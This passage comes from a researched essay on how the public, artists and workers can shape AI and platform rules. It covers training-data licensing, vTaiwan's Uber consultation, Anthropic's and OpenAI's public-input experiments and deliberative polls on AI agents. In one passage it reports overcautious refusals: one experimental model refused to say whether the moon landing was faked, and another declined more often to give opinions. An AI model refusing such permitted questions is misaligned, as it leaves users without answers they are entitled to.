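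The singers have less control over exceptions. A company that wants to use the recordings commercially must ask Serpentine, which can agree, refuse or add conditions, and the licence does not require a vote of the choirs. A user who breaks the terms must delete the recordings, but the licence does not require the user to delete a model already trained on them. Contributors to a jointly built AI system would have the same difficulty withdrawing their work.

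The project changed a specification, although curators, lawyers and a data steward did much of the work. The steward, Jennifer Ding, is also the paper's first author, so its favourable account of the intermediary comes from someone who helped run it. Future Art Ecosystems' *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training*, a summary from Serpentine, acknowledges that participatory decision-making and legal constraints were challenges. Singers usually have much less power than they did in this project. *Revising research practices for singing data collection* (2026) argues that they typically contribute at a single event, which limits their power over later licensing and access.

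### Artists as critics and artists as suppliers

An artist in residence at a delivery company is an outside critic and has no more claim to set couriers' pay than an engineer does. The argument that people should have a say in rules that bind them applies directly to a musician whose songs train a music generator, because the musician supplies that market and may have to compete with its products. Herndon and Dryhurst have been in both positions, and their role in Spawning also gave them a business interest.

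Artists with a stake have the stronger claim to take part, but they also have a reason to favour their own side, as station owners did in the spectrum auction. Artists disagree with one another, too. Robert Koch, a composer who found more than 200 of his songs in databases that may have been used to train AI, told Straight Arrow News that he didn't feel the major labels had fought for independent artists in their settlements with AI companies (*Their music may have trained AI. No one asked them either way*).

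A similar dispute followed an advertisement in January 2026 in which nearly 1,000 artists called generative AI theft. In *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic*, Hogg and Garcia (2026) object that the coalition behind the advertisement includes industry groups that mainly serve record labels and publishers. Hogg and Garcia work for policy organisations that have their own views on copyright, and the artists who signed may have been sincere. Still, a committee on training data would need to hear from independent musicians separately, because a label can gain from a deal that does little for them.

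### Effects on the market for art

There is very little evidence of how involving social scientists and artists in technical projects affects prices, pay or who gets work. The studies at Xerox and in laboratories describe changes in ideas and decisions, and the residencies produced objects and experiences. The choirs' licence excludes commercial use by default, so it provides no price for comparison.

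*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) comes closest to measuring a market outcome. On 11 November 2022, the art website DeviantArt introduced an AI image generator and began including members' work in training data by default. Among people who did not use AI, the number of works digital artists published then fell 21 percent relative to the number published by makers of physical crafts.

DeviantArt introduced the generator and the default together, so the comparison can't separate artists' objections to training from their fear of competition. It also reversed the default within days after protests, so the default alone is less likely to have caused a lasting fall in publishing. Other image generators were spreading at the time, and they threatened digital artists more than potters. Artists who published fewer works did not necessarily earn less, since some may have moved their work elsewhere.

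ArtStation, a portfolio website for professional artists, has since changed its default in the artists' favour. 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work* reports that in 2026, after pressure from its members, the site marked all new and existing projects as closed to AI training unless the artist chooses otherwise. The people whose work was at stake brought about this change to a specification. ArtStation could now check whether artists publish more or win more commissions, but it applied the new default to everyone at once and began blocking AI companies' software at the same time. Introducing the two measures separately, to randomly chosen groups of artists, would have given a much clearer answer.

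## Surveys and public deliberations on how AI should behave

ArtStation changed its default after its members protested, but governments and AI companies sometimes ask people what they want before setting a rule. Asking first can reach people who would never have complained. Taiwan did this for a ride-hailing market, and AI developers have since used similar methods to help decide how chatbots and agents should behave.

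### Taiwan's consultation on Uber

When Uber began carrying passengers in private cars in Taiwan, taxi drivers protested that its drivers had no professional licences, and the government fined the company. In 2015 officials took the dispute to vTaiwan, a consultation process that volunteer programmers had set up with the government's support.

For about four weeks, anyone could join a discussion about Uber on Polis. Published counts of voters range from about 900 to 2,000. Polis doesn't let participants reply to one another, so someone who disliked a statement had to write a better one. Voters initially split into a camp that favoured Uber and one that opposed it. By the end, large majorities of both camps agreed that drivers should register and have insurance, that Uber should pay tax, and that drivers should be free to work for several platforms. They also wanted the government to use the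 dispute to make taxi companies improve their service. Officials, Uber, taxi associations and academics then discussed these points at a meeting that vTaiwan broadcast online.

The agreement was mostly about who could enter the market and on what conditions. It left open how much of each fare should go to the driver, which Uber's British drivers later complained about.

In 2016 Taiwan's transport ministry created a new category of taxi, which takes bookings through an app and doesn't have to be yellow. Its drivers need a professional licence. Uber suspended its service in February 2017, after parliament sharply raised the fines, and came back two months later with rental cars and hired drivers. It moved to licensed taxis only after the ministry banned that arrangement in 2019. The rules included the points the public had agreed on, but regulators in many countries have demanded licences,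 insurance and tax from Uber without a public vote, so Taiwan might have adopted similar rules anyway.

The main criticism of vTaiwan is that the government did not have to act on its results. By 2018 vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues, and its organisers said the government had taken some kind of action on about 80 percent of them. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped create it, still compared it to a tiger without teeth. It counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, and it probably worked best on questions that a ministry already wanted to settle.

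### Principles from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic's experiment gave the public's answers a more direct effect, though only on a test model. The company trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written set of principles. In the method it used in 2023, a model compared two responses, picked the one that better fitted a principle, and learned from many such choices. Staff had written the constitution, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That year the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked the American public to write another.

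For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,002 adults that matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match for race because the survey company's tools didn't track it. They also screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI, since a trial without this filter had produced poor data. The filter probably improved the answers, but it excluded people who may be affected by AI even though they don't follow news about it.

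Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. Together they wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything that training on a constitution couldn't achieve, which left 275. One of the removed statements was a demand that the AI report illegal activity. Removing it was reasonable because the model had no means of reporting anything, but it put participants in much the same position as San Francisco's parents, who could rank schools but not ask for a counsellor.

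The researchers chose among the 275 statements using the group-aware consensus score, which multiplies together the rates of agreement in each opinion group. They took statements from the top of the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. Polis had found two groups, so a statement typically needed around 85 percent support in both (0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.72). The length of Anthropic's document therefore determined how popular a public principle had to be, and a shorter document would have meant a stricter test. Huang and colleagues matched the number of ideas because they wanted the training to work as it had before.

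Finally, they merged similar statements and turned each one into an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

Few of the statements divided people sharply, and Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the public could find common ground on AI. But the format made agreement easier because participants, like the respondents in Bozeman's survey of public values, could support every principle they liked without having to say, for example, how much helpfulness to give up for impartiality. When two principles conflicted, the model had to make the trade-off itself, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such choices need much more human input.

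### What the public's principles changed

The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version emphasised objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities more, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models with the same data and settings, so that only the constitutions differed:

| Measure | Public's constitution | Company's constitution |
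|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Match with Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | Higher for every political group |

The helpfulness ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a two-point gap is negligible. The 22-point gap on harm implies that raters preferred one model about 53 percent of the time. The paper calls this measure "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in a table, so it is unclear which model did better on it.

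Bias fell especially far for disability, which fits the public's principle on access. Surprisingly, principles from a representative sample produced a model that was less representative of every group's political opinions. Huang and colleagues think this happened because participants asked for impartiality, and the model responded by declining more often to give opinions. It was more forthcoming than the other model on questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why the landing was real, while the other refused to answer.

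The experiment is good evidence that changing a constitution changes a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that the public had to make the change. An engineer who thought of disability could easily have added the same principle. The public's contribution was to think of it, which is the argument from knowledge again. The two documents also differed in form, since the company's repeated some ideas (the word "harmless" appears six times) and the public's did not. The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution.

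Both models are now obsolete, but Anthropic adopted one of the public's ideas in March 2024, when it added a principle on disability rights to Claude's constitution and credited this research. Anthropic's own staff wrote the much longer constitution published in January 2026, taking comments from outside experts.

### OpenAI compares the public with its own rules

OpenAI started with its Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, and looked for places where the public disagreed with it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and a fuller exercise followed in August.

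According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All could read English, a requirement that excluded most of the world's population. Participants did not read the Model Spec. Each looked at 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Spec.

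People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. If that figure counts pairs of responses, a typical participant ranked about five of the six possible pairs among four responses in the same order as the model, compared with an average of three for random ranking. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

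The 80 percent figure does not measure approval of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec is open to interpretation and that the model doing the ranking had already learned from data on human preferences. The model might have agreed with participants because it was good at predicting what people like, even where the Spec's text supported another answer. Testing a second company's model on the same text would have been a useful check.

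OpenAI also tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a model looked for patterns, proposed edits to the Spec, and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read a million people's comments, and OpenAI concedes that a largely automated process may not seem legitimate to the public.

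The proposals then went through internal review, with mixed results. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary for business customers, gives an example of each outcome:

| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever its topic or target | Adopted |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until the company had done more research and product work |
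| Allow political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused because of the risk of mass political targeting |

Many participants had supported the two changes that OpenAI did not make. The company had a reasonable argument for refusing, which was that participants considered one request at a time, while the danger of targeted persuasion comes from millions of responses together. The 431 people who helped to weight the kidney score had a similar problem, since paired choices couldn't show them how a weight would affect a whole waiting list. But a company can use this argument against almost any request it dislikes. OpenAI could have explained the risk to the participants and asked them again, but it did not check its final proposals with them.

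OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) later described how the company generally makes these decisions. Dozens of employees write the spec, anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI credits public feedback with many changes, but the public has no vote on them.

### Asking which values are wiser

With funding from OpenAI, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tested the moral graph on a representative sample of 500 Americans. The moral graph is an early application of thick models of value, and they used it to try to avoid counting preferences. A chatbot interviewed participants about three deliberately divisive questions, including one about abortion, and participants then judged which values were wiser.

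Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had looked for advice about an abortion, often rose to the top of the graph, even though the researchers had not told anyone who the experts were. Other participants read these values and recognised something that their own had missed.

This partly answers the worry that customers would outvote couriers in such a graph. A value that few people hold can still win if many others find it wiser, so a courier's account of unpaid waiting might persuade customers who had never thought about it. However, participants in the study gave up nothing when they endorsed someone else's value, whereas customers who endorsed the courier's would get their dinner later. The study also measured what people thought of the process, not how a model trained on the graph would treat them.

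### Agents that buy and act for people

In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 503 people in the United States and India what AI agents should do, whereas the exercises so far were about what a chatbot should say. The lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, Microsoft, the payments firm PayPal and the delivery platform DoorDash as partners.

The lab used deliberative polling, in which organisers survey a representative sample of people, then give them balanced briefing materials. Participants discuss the subject in small groups, question a panel of experts, and answer the survey again. For this poll, academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials for accuracy and balance.

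Participants were happy for agents to do repetitive or low-risk tasks but wary of letting them handle medical or financial ones. They became more open to riskier tasks if the agent protected their privacy and had to get approval before finalising anything. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also preferred agents to ask about a user's cultural norms rather than guess them from location or language. Neither summary gives percentages or a separate result for shopping, so views on financial tasks are the closest guide to how people feel about agents that buy things.

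In a survey that fed into the forum, reported in Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, about eight in ten of more than 1,000 respondents preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes matters such as handling money, even if this makes them slower. Three-quarters thought automatic refunds for an AI's financial mistakes were very important. Among people who use AI daily at work, 94 percent wanted a person to step in when it makes an error. Hardly anyone had yet let an AI handle their money. The post doesn't explain how the organisation chose its respondents. *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* (Varon, 2026) also finds that consumers in the US, Britain and Canada don't yet want agents to make payments for them.

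Anthropic's employees seemed more relaxed about agents in Project Deal, perhaps because they had tried the service before answering or because they were spending the company's money.

Asking for approval is a sensible safeguard against an agent that misunderstands its owner. The man who ended up with a second identical snowboard would have stopped that purchase if his agent had asked. Approval does less to protect people from a bad price, such as the $38 for the folding bike, because nothing on the screen shows what a better agent could get. A seller whose agent resets prices hundreds of times a day can't approve every change, so it would have to approve the instructions instead. In the pricing experiments, people could hardly have predicted the prices from reading the instructions.

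People also need to know whom an agent works for. In its Model Spec, OpenAI commits to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. This would be one of the most important rules for a shopping agent, because a seller might pay the agent's maker to favour its products. A customer who never learns of a cheaper offer has no reason to ask for the refund that could correct the purchase.

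The forum's published results don't commit any company to a change. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said participants' views underscored the importance of areas the company already focuses on. A request that cost the companies money would be a harder test of whether they act on participants' views.

### Surveys and deliberation compared

A survey takes each person a few minutes and can reach thousands. Deliberation takes hours, so it involves fewer people and may leave out those who work long shifts or have small children unless the organisers pay them and fit around their schedules. But it gives participants a chance to learn what a choice involves before they make it.

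| Exercise | Who took part | What they did | Who decided what to do with the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| vTaiwan on Uber | Anyone who chose to | Wrote statements and voted on them | The government |
| Collective Constitutional AI | A sample of US adults who knew of generative AI | Wrote statements and voted on them | The researchers, for a test model |
| OpenAI's 2025 exercise | English readers in 19 countries | Ranked a chatbot's responses | OpenAI |
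| Moral graph | A sample of US adults | Explained their values and compared them with others' | No one had to act on them |
| Stanford forum | Samples from the US and India | Read, questioned experts and discussed | Each partner company |

Surveying people before and after a deliberation doesn't reliably show how much they learned from it, because news reports could also change their minds in the meantime. Stanford's researchers therefore often survey a control group that doesn't deliberate. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes deliberations with about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of about 1,000 who only answered the surveys. The two groups had similar backgrounds and initial attitudes to AI, so if the participants' views changed more, the deliberation is the most likely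 reason.

The lab has also used control groups in deliberations on subjects closer to companies' products and to the law. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports on a forum that Meta held about AI glasses and other wearables, and examines what participants learned and how they differed from a control group. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers a 2025 deliberation on a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions in areas such as work, housing and health care. It involved 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The Colorado groups are so small that comparing them can reveal a large shift in opinion but not a modest one.

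A control group can show that deliberation changed people's views, but not that it improved them. Participants learn from the materials organisers give them, and a company that helps choose the topics can leave out awkward ones. Outside reviewers, like those at the Stanford forum, can catch a misleading briefing, but they may have less say over whether the agenda includes a topic such as couriers' pay.

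Neither method settles who should have the last word, and the public's views on that question are mixed. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 38 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But in a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research organisations, 72 percent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Many people apparently distrust politicians but still want someone other than the company to set limits.

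### A randomly selected council

A 2026 proposal would give the final say over AI models' constitutions to a randomly selected council instead of developers. Like a jury, the council would consist of ordinary people with time to hear the evidence. Its members would not need to win elections or please an employer, and lobbyists couldn't know in advance whom to influence. If developers had to follow its choice, the council would rank much higher on Arnstein's ladder than any of the exercises in the table.

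That condition is the first difficulty, because a company could agree to be bound and then withdraw when a decision proved expensive. The council would probably need a law to back it, and it isn't obvious whose law, or whose citizens, should decide for a chatbot that people use in most countries.

Whoever writes the drafts would also have considerable influence, because a council given three constitutions can choose only among those three. Its members could not easily predict how a given sentence would affect a model's behavior. They would need to see how models trained on each draft behave, and to have their own staff, as Philadelphia's residents did, to propose other drafts.

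Accountability is another weak point, because voters can't remove a council they never elected. Supporters can answer that voters can't remove a company's policy team either, and that the council would at least resemble the public. It could also publish its reasons and replace its members every year.

For a market, the most serious objection is that random selection favours large groups. If one in a hundred adults in a city delivers meals, a random council of 50 has about a 61 percent chance (0.99^50) of including no couriers. The organisers could reserve seats for couriers, but someone would have to decide how many, which is the same problem as deciding whether to count people equally or groups equally in the vote on *w*. A random council might be better suited to setting limits that protect everybody, such as a pay floor, while a separate committee of couriers, customers and restaurants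 negotiates the rest.

### How far views on chatbots apply to markets

People's wishes about how an agent should treat them probably also apply in AI-mediated markets. Someone who wants a chatbot to admit uncertainty will most likely want a shopping agent to admit that it hasn't checked every shop. The demands for disclosure, approval, refunds and human help also make sense for both couriers and customers on a delivery app.

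Views on what a chatbot should say are a poor guide to how a market should divide money or work. A developer can often satisfy two people who want different things from a chatbot. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, has a small set of fixed rules and a larger set of defaults that users can change, so one person can have blunt answers and another gentle ones. But a platform can't give each person a private value of *w*, because when Ana and Ben are both waiting for the same order, only one of them can get it.

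Participants in these exercises also answered mainly as users, thinking much more about whether an agent would respect their own wishes than about what it might do to the person on the other side of the deal. An agent that always asks permission, explains itself and offers refunds could still push every courier's pay as low as possible. The Colorado deliberation came closer to addressing this concern, because it dealt with people whom an algorithm judges for a job or a home, whether or not they chose to use it. vTaiwan came closer still, but it focused more on who may drive than on what drivers should earn.

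To ask about the trade-off directly, a platform could recruit customers, couriers and restaurant owners and show them simulated waits, fees and earnings at several values of *w*. After letting them question one another, it could ask each group which value it would accept. A control group could see the same figures without the discussion. DoorDash has the delivery records for such a simulation, and through the Stanford forum it has already worked with researchers who know how to run the deliberation and the survey.
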